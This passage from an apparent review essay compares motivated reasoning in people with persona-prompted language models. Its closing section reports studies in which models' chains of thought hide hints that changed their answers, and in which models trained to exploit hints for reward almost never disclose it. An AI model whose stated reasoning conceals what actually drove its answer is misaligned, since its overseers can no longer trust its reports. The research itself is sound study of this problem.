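| Other side, true | 0.24 | 0.12 | -0.21 | -0.07 |

None of the eight numbers in the first two rows is positive, though three are too small to distinguish from zero. If reflection helped people believe what suits their side, the numbers would be positive. But reflective Democrats were no better than other Democrats at seeing through slanted headlines that favoured Democrats.

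The bottom row has an exception that fits Kahan's theory. Reflective Republicans on Mechanical Turk were *less* likely than other Republicans to believe true headlines that favoured Democrats. The gap was larger for false headlines of the same kind, so they were still better at telling the two apart. Ross and colleagues suggest that the choice of headlines might be responsible, that conservatives might be more prone to motivated reasoning, or that their Republican group mixed libertarians, who tend to do well on the test, with social conservatives. They add that inaccurate prior beliefs could have kept reflection from helping. A reflective Republican who has read mostly conservative news may find a true headline about a Democratic success implausible without wanting to reject it. The Mechanical Turk result comes from 184 people, and the corresponding figure on Lucid was too small to count.

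On Mechanical Turk, reflective people were less willing to share almost everything, and they were no keener to share true news. When deciding what to share, reflective Republicans were no better than other Republicans at preferring true headlines to false ones.

In a more recent British study, *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026) also measured bias directly. They collected 4,963 ratings of news messages from 504 people, following an analysis plan published in advance. People favoured messages that suited their views, on both political and non-political topics. The study also examined cognitive reflection and inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response. On political topics, greater reflection was more likely to be associated with less bias than with more bias, but Borghi and colleagues describe the associations as probably small. The results for inhibitory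 control were inconclusive. This is some evidence against the idea that reflection amplifies bias, but it is not evidence that reflection does much to protect people from bias.

### Party, values and knowledge in Germany

In the United States, party, political values and factual beliefs are so closely linked that they are hard to separate. Germany has more parties, and people with similar values often support different ones. In *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* (September 2026), Stolp, Finn and colleagues used this difference to compare the influence of party with that of values. They also asked whether more knowledgeable people are more biased.

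Their method borrows from signal detection theory, which distinguishes between people's ability to tell true claims from false ones and any systematic lean in their answers. Participants judged 20 factual claims about climate and energy or about migration and security. The correct answer suited the left for half of the claims and the right for the other half. For example, the claim that Arctic summer ice covered about a third more area in 1980 than now is true, which suits the left. The claim that Germany's greenhouse gas emissions are still rising every year is false, and rejecting it suits the right.

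A person's bias is the difference between their accuracy on the right-friendly and left-friendly halves of the claims, after converting each percentage to a standard scale on which 50% is zero. Someone who gets 70% of the right-friendly claims correct and 50% of the left-friendly ones has a bias of 0.52 to the right. The average bias was 0.50 to the right on migration and security and 0.23 to the left on climate.

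In the main study of 1,359 people, the size of a person's bias was only weakly correlated with political knowledge (0.15) and almost uncorrelated with education (0.01). Stolp and colleagues take this as support for motivated reasoning, because it shows that bias is not just ignorance. But at the start of their paper they say that motivated reasoning predicts more bias in people with more knowledge, and a correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2% of the differences in bias between people. The measurements were also noisy, which would make any real link look weaker. They did not test cognitive reflection, so the result applies only to knowledge and education.

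Five political values, including attachment to tradition and concern about immigration, explained about 44% of the differences in bias between people, while party identification alone explained about 28%. Adding party to the values raised the total by only 2 percentage points. Kahan's theory can accommodate this, since he thinks cultural values indicate which group a person belongs to better than party does.

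However, the values questions are hard to separate from beliefs about the facts. One was whether it worries people that more and more foreigners are coming into the country. Someone who agrees probably already believes that immigration causes problems, and would expect bad crime figures before seeing any. Participants also received no new evidence and had to answer from what they knew or could guess. Their errors may therefore reflect which news they had followed over the years, and the scale can't show whether they followed it out of loyalty, out of interest or because their household watched it.

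## Whether skilled reasoners produce better one-sided arguments

The table experiments recorded only a choice between two answers, so they can't show whether clever people come up with better reasons for what they already believe. Other researchers have asked people to write down their reasons.

### Counting reasons on both sides

Perkins (2019), in *Learning to reason*, describes experiments he ran at Harvard in the 1980s with two assistants, Barbara Bushey and Michael Farady. The three described the work in a better-known 1991 book chapter, and a journal published the original project report decades later. Participants read a question about a current issue, such as whether a nuclear weapons freeze would make a world war less likely. They gave a quick yes or no, then wrote down every thought they had about the question, including points they might later discard. Perkins avoided the word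 "argument" in the instructions in case it made people defensive. Two judges then counted the separate reasons for and against each person's answer.

Most people wrote little, mostly in support of their own answer. First-year students at a prestigious law school gave an average of 4.1 reasons for their own side and 0.9 for the other. High school students in a debate class gave 2.7 and 0.5. Researchers now call this imbalance myside bias, a term that may have first appeared in Perkins's report.

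Participants also took the Quick Word Test, a short vocabulary test that stands in for an IQ test. The table shows how their scores correlated with the reasons they gave.

| Participants and measure | Own side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| 99 college, graduate and law students, number of reasons | 0.37 | -0.08 |
| The same 99 students, judges' rating of the reasons | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 20 high school students, number of reasons before prompting | 0.53 | -0.18 |
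| The same 20 students, number of reasons after prompting | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Among the 99 students, those with higher scores gave more reasons for their own side but no more for the other side. Perkins concludes that more intelligent people were somewhat more biased. This is true of the proportions, since one opposing reason is a quarter of the list for someone who gives three reasons for their own view, but a sixth for someone who gives five. However, the more intelligent students did not leave out opposing reasons that others mentioned. The pattern resembles the gun-control result, where numeracy helped mainly when the right answer was welcome.

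Among another 36 high school students, however, test scores had no clear relation to the number of reasons they gave on either side, and Perkins could not explain why this group differed.

The order of the task may also have exaggerated the imbalance. Participants had to answer yes or no before writing anything, so they were explaining a decision they had just made. Even someone who had weighed both sides fairly would probably list more reasons for the side they chose.

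### Asking for the other side

People might give few opposing reasons because they can't think of any. To test this, an interviewer prompted 20 high school students after they had written their first list. The interviewer asked for reasons on the other side, and for a set number of further reasons, but never gave a hint about the issue itself.

The students at first gave an average of 3.5 reasons for their own side and 0.7 for the other. When prompted, they added 3.8 for their own side and 4.9 for the other, which left the two sides almost balanced. They also picked the two strongest reasons on each side. Those for their own side were mostly on the first list, but an average of 1.55 of the two opposing reasons came up only after prompting. The students could therefore find good objections to their own view but had stopped before they found them, much as selective effort would predict.

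Prompting did less to change their opinions. Three of the 20 switched sides. Those with higher test scores were less likely to change their confidence, and when they did, they tended to become more confident in their original answer.

It is unclear whether, after prompting, higher intelligence still helped people argue their own side more than the opposing one. The correlation between intelligence and the number of opposing reasons rose from -0.18 to 0.40 after prompting, but with only 20 people the true value of the second correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.7. More intelligent students may produce more reasons on both sides once someone asks for them.

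A simple request also helped. When Perkins's team told another 20 students to give as many reasons as possible and to consider both sides, opposing reasons rose from 0.8 to 2.0, while reasons for their own side fell slightly.

Training in argument did not reliably have this effect. Over two semesters, the debate students gained one reason for their own side and none for the other, even though debaters have to argue both sides and their teacher stressed this. Perkins's 16-lesson course, in which students practised finding reasons against their own position, almost doubled the number of opposing reasons, from 1.2 to 2.3. Neither result has an untrained comparison group, but students in ordinary education gain only about a tenth of a reason per year, according to Perkins's earlier research.

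Personal decisions produced more balanced lists. Perkins also recruited 39 adults who were struggling with a major choice, such as one about work or marriage. On average, they listed 4.7 reasons for the option they leaned towards and 4.0 against it, compared with 2.5 and 1.4 on the nuclear freeze. This shows that the same people can reason one-sidedly about politics and even-handedly about their own lives. It doesn't show that most personal decisions are balanced, because people who are stuck on a decision are bound to see both sides of it.

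### How knowledgeable people treat arguments they dislike

*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) describes two experiments on how people respond to others' arguments, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University in New York. The students rated the strength of four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action. The arguments came from political parties and campaign groups such as the National Rifle Association, and students in earlier testing had, on average, found them about equally strong. The researchers repeatedly told participants to set their feelings aside.

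Participants also answered 17 questions about politics, such as what share of Congress it takes to override a president's veto. The most knowledgeable third consistently rated arguments for their own side as stronger. The least knowledgeable third showed no clear bias in three of the four comparisons (two issues in each of two experiments). In the fourth, on gun control, they were as biased as the most knowledgeable third.

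The computer recorded how long people spent on each argument. Students who knew a lot or had strong opinions spent 25 to 50% longer on arguments against their view than on arguments for it. In the second experiment, the researchers asked people what they had been thinking. Unwelcome arguments prompted more thoughts than welcome ones, almost all of them critical. The most knowledgeable students wrote more thoughts, and their thoughts were more one-sided.

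Of the human results, this is the closest to the popular picture of clever people arguing away evidence they dislike. But the evidence that knowledge made the written thoughts more one-sided is weak (p = 0.047), and the argument ratings compare groups of only about 20 students. In a later study of eight issues, Taber and two other colleagues found that the size of the bias again depended on political knowledge, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

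Knowledgeable people also avoided opposing arguments when they could. In another task, students chose eight of 16 arguments to read, seeing only which organisation had supplied each one. The knowledgeable students took 70 to 75% of their arguments from their own side. Someone who reads this way for years will have plenty of material for one-sided arguments, whatever their reasoning ability.

The experiments can show only so much about reasoning skill because nobody judged whether the students' objections were any good. A student who knows the research on gun laws might also spend longer on a campaign group's argument because she can see what is wrong with it.

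The other problem is that their test measured knowledge of political facts, and a person can know how many votes override a veto without being good at finding flaws in an argument. Steinmetz and Asbrock (2025), in *From political to democratic sophistication*, argue that researchers originally used "political sophistication" to mean how people organise their thinking about politics, but later measured it by testing what people know.

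### Whether intelligence matters at all

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested whether intelligence protects people from myside bias. In two experiments with 1,484 university students, they compared groups with different stakes in a question. Smokers, for example, were less willing than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. Across eight comparisons, they found very little evidence that intelligence reduced the bias.

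They also gave American students a safety report on a car that was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill people in the other vehicle. When it was a German car on American roads, 78% wanted to ban it. When it was an American car, the Ford Explorer, on German roads, 51% thought Germany should ban it. More able and less able students were equally biased.

Stanovich and Maggie Toplak asked students to write arguments for and against controversial proposals, including making university students pay the full cost of their education. The students wrote more arguments for their own side, but the imbalance was again unrelated to ability.

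Paul Klaczynski and colleagues studied the quality of people's arguments rather than the quantity. They gave people flawed experiments whose conclusions either agreed or disagreed with their opinions, then assessed their criticisms. People with better verbal skills wrote better criticisms of both kinds of experiment. People tended to be harsher on the experiments that disagreed with their opinions, and this difference did not vary with verbal skill.

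Most of these studies tested university students, whose ability varies less than that of the general population, so they may have missed a real effect in either direction. But Perkins also tested university students and found an effect, as did Taber and Lodge.

### Why the results disagree

Perkins found that more intelligent people were more one-sided, Taber and Lodge found that more knowledgeable people were more biased, and Stanovich and his colleagues found that ability made no difference.

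Different instructions might explain the conflict with Perkins's results. His participants wrote down whatever came to mind, while Toplak and Stanovich asked for both sides. If able people look for opposing reasons only when asked, they will write longer and more lopsided lists in Perkins's task but not in Toplak and Stanovich's. Perkins's prompting experiment fits this explanation but was too small to confirm it.

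Stanovich and West argued that able people don't realise they should set their opinions aside in everyday reasoning, because nobody tells them to. Able people do avoid bias better in some logic problems, where the instructions warn them to ignore what they believe. For instance, they have to accept that if everything people smoke is healthy and people smoke cigarettes, then cigarettes are healthy.

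This does not explain Taber and Lodge's results, because they told participants to be objective and the knowledgeable students were still the most biased. That instruction is much harder to follow when judging a political argument, which has no agreed strength, than when solving a logic problem, which has a definite answer that a careful person can find by ignoring their beliefs.

Taber and Lodge's result probably conflicts with Stanovich and West's because Taber and Lodge measured political knowledge, while Stanovich and West measured general ability. Knowledgeable people have stronger opinions and more facts to support them, and ability alone provides neither. Task differences do not explain the conflict, since Stanovich and West also asked students to rate political arguments, in their case about abortion. If the difference in measures does explain it, Taber and Lodge's result is evidence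 that knowing more about a subject helps people argue for their side, but not that reasoning better does.

### Reasoning as a way to persuade

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offer an explanation for why people who can see both sides so often don't. Their argumentative theory of reasoning holds that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and judge whether to believe others' arguments. Someone trying to persuade a listener has little use for reasons against their own position, so we would expect myside bias. We would also expect people to examine their own arguments less carefully than other people's.

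Mercier illustrates people's laziness in producing arguments with two friends choosing a restaurant. Sylvia, who suggests a Japanese one, could work out whether Helen likes raw fish, minds the price or has eaten Japanese food recently, and prepare an answer to every objection. It is easier to say that the place is good and wait for Helen's reply. If Helen says that Japanese restaurants can be expensive, Sylvia can tell her that this one is cheap. But a listener who accepts a bad argument may end up believing something false, so listeners have good reason to be critical.

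Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested this by tricking people into judging their own arguments. They gave 237 Americans five short logic problems and asked them to choose an answer to each and explain it. In a problem of this kind, a shop might sell apples among other fruit, with none of the apples organic, and participants would have to work out what follows about the shop's fruit. The correct answer is that some of it is not organic.

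Participants then saw each problem again, with their own earlier answer and another person's answer and explanation, and could change their answer. On one problem, the researchers presented each participant's real answer and explanation as someone else's, and told the participant they had given a different answer.

About half of the participants noticed the switch or said afterwards that they had. Among the rest, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of their arguments for right ones, so they were better than chance at telling good arguments from bad.

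In a second experiment, 174 people gave a quick answer and then had to justify it, with the option of changing it. They rarely changed their answers, and were about as likely to abandon a right one (13%) as a wrong one (17%). But when the researchers later showed people their own arguments as if they were someone else's, those who didn't notice rejected 69% of their arguments for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones.

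These results fit the theory well. People mostly wrote post-hoc rationalizations of their first intuition, and they could often see the flaws once they thought the argument was someone else's. But the switch also meant that someone who had answered wrongly now saw the correct answer labelled as their own. They may have kept it because it looked right rather than because they had found a flaw in the other argument.

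The experiment also doesn't show whether the best reasoners are just as lazy about their own arguments. The main results exclude people who noticed the switch, and, as Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out, these tended to be the people who did well on the problems. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had solved the switched problem said they had noticed, against 41% of those who had not. The people who didn't notice may not have been paying much attention.

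The theory mainly concerns reasoning in general, not differences between people. If reasoning is for persuading, better reasoners might build stronger cases for their own side, as Perkins's students did. But they should also be better at spotting weak cases from others. Taber and Lodge's knowledgeable students were also strict with opposing arguments, but without correct answers to compare against, we can't tell whether their strictness was justified.

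### Number, quality and persuasion

The studies mostly measured how many arguments people wrote, but a person who writes more arguments does not necessarily write better ones. Also, an argument that experts rate highly might not persuade anyone.

| Study | Number of arguments | Quality as others judged it | Whether they persuaded anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins | Yes | Yes, one rating for each side | No |
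| Taber and Lodge | Yes, as written thoughts | No | No |
| Toplak and Stanovich | Yes | No | No |
| Klaczynski and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Trouche and colleagues | No | Only whether the answer was right | Yes, the people who wrote them |

Perkins's quality ratings add little to his counts. Each judge rated a person's reasons on one side as a whole, and the rating closely followed the number of reasons, with a correlation of 0.67 for a person's own side. More intelligent students may therefore have earned higher ratings by writing more reasons rather than better ones.

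Among these studies, only Trouche and colleagues' shows how persuasive people's arguments were, and arguments for correct answers were more persuasive. In the first experiment, people accepted their own arguments, disguised as someone else's, 59% of the time when the answer was correct and 34% when it was wrong. In the second, the figures were 57% and 31%. This is reassuring about logic problems, where a reader can check the answer, but political questions are harder to check. The researchers also did not test whether better reasoners wrote more persuasive arguments for wrong answers.

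People's opinions of their own arguments are a poor measure of argument quality. In *The Illusion of Argument Justification*, Fisher and Keil asked people to rate how well they could justify a position, before and after writing an argument for it. People misjudged their ability, and by more when they cared more about the issue.

To test the popular claim properly, researchers would have to have skilled and less skilled people argue for the same false conclusion, then measure how far the arguments change the minds of readers who don't know the answer. None of these studies did that, though researchers have run similar tests with language models.

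## Language models told to hold a political identity

The quickest way to run a motivated-reasoning experiment on a language model is to give it a political persona, a description in the prompt of the person it should answer as. A persona can be as short as "You are a left-leaning social media user", and it stands in for the party allegiance that human participants already have.

An experimenter can give the same model both a Republican and a Democratic identity and compare the answers. Volunteers can't be randomly assigned a party, so in the human experiments party was always correlated with schooling, news habits and much else. But a model told to be a Republican also draws on what its training text says Republicans believe about guns and taxes, so a partisan gap between personas could still come from beliefs rather than loyalty.

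Language models have been able to imitate partisans for some years. In *Out of One, Many* (2022), GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, predicted whether people in a national election survey had voted for Donald Trump in 2016. Its predictions matched the reported votes of 97% of strong partisans but only 62% of independents. Strong partisans are easy to imitate because most of their answers can be predicted from their party alone.

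### What a one-line identity does

In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) asked six small open models how likely they were to endorse a message, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). The messages were 7,730 tweets from the start of the war in Ukraine and 3,532 passages from news articles. Half of each set used a slogan, name-calling, loaded language or an appeal to fear. Each model answered as a typical social media user, as a left-leaning user and as a right-leaning user. The table shows the average scores for the two political personas.

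| Messages | Left-leaning persona | Right-leaning persona | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets without persuasion techniques | 3.36 | 3.43 | 0.08 |
| Tweets with persuasion techniques | 2.41 | 3.43 | 1.02 |
| News without persuasion techniques | 3.15 | 3.39 | 0.24 |
| News with persuasion techniques | 3.04 | 3.55 | 0.52 |

Changing one phrase in the prompt moved the models' answers to loaded tweets by one point on a five-point scale. The models replied with a single number and no chain of thought, so they did not need written reasoning to reach a partisan answer.

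The scores are only loosely comparable to the human results, because endorsing a tweet is not a mistake and Antelmi and colleagues say that their scores do not measure a change of belief. The right-leaning persona may have scored loaded tweets higher because of what those tweets said about the war, or because the models associate right-wing users with that kind of language.

### Four human studies rerun without an identity

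In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, a team led from the University of Rochester used language models to rerun four American political experiments from 2013 to 2016, which had tested 8,558 people. James Druckman, a political scientist on the team, had co-written three of the original studies. Participants read about a policy and said how strongly they supported it, so there was no correct answer, unlike in a contingency-table task.

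The original researchers tried to strengthen or weaken people's motives. In a study of a 2007 energy law, participants who expected to have to justify their party affiliation agreed more with their party's position. In another study, researchers told people that the parties were far apart on oil drilling or on the DREAM Act, an immigration bill. A third used politicized claims to cast doubt on the science of fracking and carbon nanotubes, and a fourth dealt with tax cuts and an education bill.

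The Rochester team gave the same texts to ten models, one reasoning model and one ordinary model from each of five developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Most came from the developers' smaller and cheaper ranges. In the main runs, the models had no persona.

The team then checked whether the conditions that raised or lowered support among people did the same among models. They used Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. Only three of the 22 correlations they could calculate were distinguishable from zero, and the highest was 0.53, for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on the energy law. The researchers conclude that models without a persona do not reproduce human motivated reasoning.

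The models declined to answer too often for the other 18 correlations to be calculated. Reasoning models accounted for 11 of those cases, and Claude 4.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, gave too few answers in all four studies. In the energy study, Claude 3 Haiku declined only when the prompt asked it to justify its party affiliation.

That refusal points to a weakness in the design. Hearing that Democrats back a bill motivates a reader who is a Democrat, but to a model without a party it is only a fact about the bill. The failure to reproduce the human pattern therefore shows how these models behave by default, but is little evidence of how they would behave if given a side.

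The team also asked the ordinary models to write out their reasoning before answering. Their answers still did not follow the human pattern. In two of the studies, models gave an opinion on a policy and rated the arguments for and against it. When GPT-4o mini wrote out its reasoning, the correlation between its opinions and ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.79 in one study and from 0.39 to 0.65 in the other. The other models showed similar gains in most comparisons. Writing out the reasoning seems to have tied opinions more closely to the arguments, though these models had no assigned political identity to defend.

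### Why two papers seem to disagree

The title of a 2025 paper by Dash and colleagues, *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, states the opposite conclusion. As the Rochester team describes the paper, models given traits such as a political affiliation or a gender behaved in biased ways that resemble motivated reasoning.

The Rochester team suggests that any "motivations" a model shows may depend heavily on the identity in its prompt. To test this, they reran the fracking and nanotube study with personas built from ten traits, including party, ideology, income and interest in politics. The personas changed the models' answers, but the correlations with human answers stayed below 0.24.

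This check doesn't settle the matter, because it did not measure a partisan gap. The team gave the models a mix of personas that matched the original participants, then compared overall support in each of the 12 conditions with the human figures. If Democratic and Republican personas had moved in opposite directions, the average could have stayed the same. The two papers can both be right, because a persona might push a model firmly to one side even if a group of such personas poorly represents the American public.

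### Do more capable models show a wider gap?

The more important question about AI is whether a persona biases better models more than weaker ones, rather than whether it can bias a model at all. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*. They had models of different sizes decide whether a message is hate speech, a task with right answers.

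The researchers first had each model answer a 62-question political test while playing each of 200,000 invented people. The test places a person on two scales, economic left to right and socially libertarian to authoritarian. For each model, the researchers then picked 400 of the most extreme personas and had the model judge the same messages while playing each one. The written messages were 10,000 statements that already had labels.

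Meta's Llama 3.1 family of open models includes a small version with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a large one with 70 billion, so the two sizes can be compared. The table compares personas from two opposite corners of the political test.

| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Llama 3.1, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a persona | 77% | 78% |
| Average accuracy with personas | 79% | 78% |
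| Labelled hate speech, left-libertarian personas | 31.3% | 36.7% |
| Labelled hate speech, right-authoritarian personas | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| Difference between the personas | 2.4 points | 5.2 points |

The difference between the personas was about twice as large in the bigger model. Civelli and colleagues also found that personas from the same corner agreed with each other more often than personas from different corners, and that this gap was widest in the larger models.

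The larger model was no better at the task, which casts doubt on reading the result as amplification. Civelli and colleagues attribute the effect to larger models adopting personas better. The personas also changed how readily a model labelled text as hate speech, but had little effect on its accuracy. With left-libertarian personas, the 70-billion-parameter version caught 84% of the real hate speech, compared with 74% with right-authoritarian ones, but it also raised more false alarms.

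The researchers found a similar pattern in two models that judged whether memes were hateful. Personas from the same two corners differed by 1.3 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter one. But the smaller model labelled only 3 to 6% of the memes hateful, so its personas had little room to differ.

Civelli and colleagues also tested 688 statements attacking political groups, such as communists or conservatives. All of them were hate speech, so failing to label one as such was always an error. This makes the task more like the one with congenial and uncongenial tables. The personas tended to defend their own side and play down the harm in attacks on the other.

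*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) gave four models 19 personas, including a lifelong Democrat, a lifelong Republican and supporters of Barack Obama and Donald Trump. The models answered questions from 24 sets covering subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. The researchers counted a persona as biased if it did significantly worse on at least one set than a persona described only as "Human". In GPT-4-Turbo, the most capable of the four, 42% of personas were biased, compared with 80 to 100% in the others. But the share rose from 80% in the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 to 100% in the November version, so newer models are not always less biased.

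*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compares reasoning models with similar models that do not reason at length, using 30 non-political questions designed to reveal common human biases. The reasoning models had slightly higher bias scores in all four families, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.157). With only 30 questions, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

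| Study | Comparison | What happened in the more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo and three weaker models | Fewer personas lost accuracy |
| Civelli and colleagues | Llama 3.1 with 70 and 8 billion parameters | Personas differed more, with no gain in accuracy |
| *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* | Reasoning and ordinary models, mostly without personas | No consistent difference, and no measure of a partisan gap |
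| Antelmi and colleagues | Six models of similar size | Not tested |
| *The Long Road to the Same Answer* | Reasoning and ordinary models, no personas | No reliable difference |

None of these five studies tests amplification in Kahan and colleagues' sense. Such a test would need several models that differ in how well they read a neutral table. Each would be tested as both a liberal and a conservative, on political tables whose correct answer suits one side or the other. The results would show whether the models that do best on the skin-cream table also have the widest gap between their liberal and conservative answers on gun control.

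### Acting out a partisan

Even if an experiment of that kind found amplification, the model might only be acting out its assigned persona. One of the instructions that Gupta and colleagues used was "Your responses should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona." If a model is given this instruction and the persona of a gun-rights campaigner, and then misreads a table, it may be doing what the prompt asked, whereas Kahan's participants had no such instruction.

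Gupta and colleagues also told ChatGPT-3.5 to answer as a physically disabled person. It scored 33% lower on average than when it answered as an able-bodied person, although when asked directly it denied that physical disability affects mathematical ability. In 58% of the wrong answers, it declined to answer and gave the disability as the reason. These errors can't be motivated reasoning, because failing a chemistry test doesn't protect a group's standing. The model was reproducing a prejudice about the person it had been told to be. Instructions to avoid stereotypes made little or no difference.

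Political personas carry stereotypes too. The Obama-supporter persona outscored the Trump-supporter persona on ethics questions, and the Trump supporter's drops in score varied far more across subjects. If the Trump-supporter persona misread a gun-control table, the model might be portraying someone loyal to his side or someone careless with numbers. A skin-cream table would help distinguish these, since carelessness would lower the score there too. It would not distinguish a model whose own reading of the table is biased from one that gives the answer it predicts a partisan would give.

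The wording of the persona also matters. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) compares several ways of giving a model a Democratic or Republican identity, in studies of how partisans misjudge one another. In one of these studies, Mistral-Small showed no detectable gap for Democrats when given a questionnaire-style persona (a t-statistic of 0.55, where about 2 is the usual threshold), but a clear gap when instructed to portray the person (5.10).

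Role-play could also make bias falsely appear to grow with capability. More capable models are usually better at imitating a partisan, including the partisan's mistakes, so their answers in character would look more biased even if their own reading of the evidence had improved. Testing a model without a persona would show whether it can solve the problem, but not why it answers differently in character.

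A model can also give partisan reasons as part of playing its assigned role. In *Mind the (Belief) Gap* (2025), models given Republican or Democratic identities chose partners for a task in a mental health setting. One Republican agent said it chose partners who emphasized accountability, which matched its "belief in maintaining order and discipline". A Democratic agent said it liked its partners' compassion. Both explanations are fluent and fit the assigned identities, but they don't show what caused the choices.

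### Experiments the models may have read

Language models learn from text that includes psychology papers and news coverage of those papers. Kahan and colleagues' table is widely reproduced with its correct answer, and later researchers often reused its four numbers. A model could recognise the table and give the right answer without comparing any rates, which could hide a partisan gap. It could also recognise the experiment and repeat its famous result, with a liberal persona misreading one version and a conservative persona misreading the other, which would produce a partisan gap from memory.

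The Rochester team acknowledges that some of its models may have learned about the policies in its four studies, which date from 2013 to 2016. It suggests repeating the work with events too recent to be in the models' training data. Civelli and colleagues took a similar precaution by leaving out the part of their meme collection that models had probably seen in training.

A model that has seen a study in its training data won't necessarily copy the results. The four experiments that the Rochester team reran had been public for years, and the models mostly failed to reproduce their findings. Memorization is a larger concern when a persona experiment does find the human pattern, because the researchers then have to show that the model didn't learn it from a description of the human study. Using new numbers and unfamiliar topics would solve most of this problem.

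### No friends to lose

Unlike the people in Kahan's account, a model told to be a Republican has no social standing to protect, and its identity lasts only as long as the conversation. Any partisan gap it shows therefore has a different cause.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, give a reason to think this difference matters less than it seems. The paper, mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, presents a theory of human behaviour and reports no experiment on whether models reason in a motivated way. It treats a person as something like a language model, trained on a culture, that acts by completing a pattern. The person implicitly asks, "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" On this view, the approval and disapproval of others have already taught people what someone like them would say,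 so they don't weigh the consequences of losing friends each time they read a table.

Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state and have to keep in mind, from implicit norms, which have become habits through repetition. They describe quick intuition as a short chain of thought and careful thinking as a long one. In the bat-and-ball problem, only the long chain reaches the right answer. Longer chains normally help, but an implicit norm tied to a person's identity can steer the reasoning.

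They illustrate this with an invented supporter of gun control reading Kahan's table:

1. The reader identifies with the belief that gun control works.
2. A quick look at the table seems to confirm it.
3. The reader compares the rates to be sure, and finds that they favour the cities without a ban.
4. The reader decides that the calculation must be wrong or that the figures mean something else.
5. The reader argues that the two groups of cities were probably different to begin with, so the raw number of improved cities is the better guide.
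6. The reader concludes that the ban reduced crime.

Leibo and colleagues add that numeracy makes the excuse in step 5 easier to find. They attribute this to Kahan's experiment, although his participants gave no reasons for their answers. Kahan's explanation is different, since his numerate reader likes the first impression and stops at step 2. Ballarini and Sloman's results fit Kahan's explanation better, because their numerate students mostly picked the correct method from a list even when its answer was unwelcome. Leibo and colleagues' theory is also meant to explain a widening of the gap that Stagnaro and colleagues did not find in their large replication.

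Step 5 also includes the objection that cities that ban handguns may well differ from cities that do not. This is a sound reason to doubt that the ban caused any change in crime, but it is no reason to prefer raw totals. Participants had to say only which conclusion the figures supported, so a skilled reasoner could doubt that the ban caused the change and still answer correctly.

Applying the theory to AI also risks circular reasoning. Leibo and colleagues use language models as a picture of the human mind to explain a human finding, so that finding can't count as evidence that language models behave the same way. The theory does imply a testable prediction, that when an identity is at stake, reasoning becomes more biased as the chain of thought gets longer. Prompting models to reason first did not make them more biased in the Rochester team's study, but those models had no identity at stake.

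The theory also suggests that personas are a weak test. A persona in a prompt is closer to an explicit norm, which the model has only just read, while a lifelong allegiance is an implicit one. Leibo and colleagues argue that implicit norms usually override explicit ones when they conflict, and compare this to how retraining changes a model's behaviour more reliably than prompting. A better imitation of Kahan's partisans would therefore be a model trained to lean left or right, then given the table with no mention of politics in its instructions. Researchers could build such a model, since Civelli and colleagues describe earlier work that used further training to move models towards a chosen ideology.

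## Language models that justify an answer chosen for another reason

A model told to answer as a Republican may only be playing a role. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the model no identity and favouring one answer in another way, such as through a hint in the prompt, an opinion from the user, a reward during training or interference from an attacker. Most of these experiments use questions with known answers, so it is usually clear when the model's answer is wrong.

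How often such a pull changes a model's answer is separate from how convincing the model's explanation is. A model that changes one answer in a thousand and justifies it well poses a different problem from one that changes half its answers and justifies them badly.

### Hints that the explanation leaves out

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added a cue to reasoning problems, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert or worked examples whose answer positions followed a pattern. The cue shifted the models' answers, but their chains of thought did not mention it. Later work builds on this experiment.

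In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether reasoning models disclose hints that change their answers. They added six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and a visual pattern, to multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned using it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. In the remaining cases, the model gave other reasons for choosing the hinted option. Those chains of thought were longer than the ones that mentioned the hint, so lack of space was not the cause.

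Rewarding correct final answers made the models' output slightly more likely to mention the hints they used, but the improvement soon levelled off. When training instead taught models to exploit hints for reward, their output mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Some reasoning models usually acknowledge the hints that change their answers. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 reasoning models with published weights, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. In those cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

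These percentages depend on the classification method. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. When the hint was a user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. Small differences between models or between papers therefore mean little.

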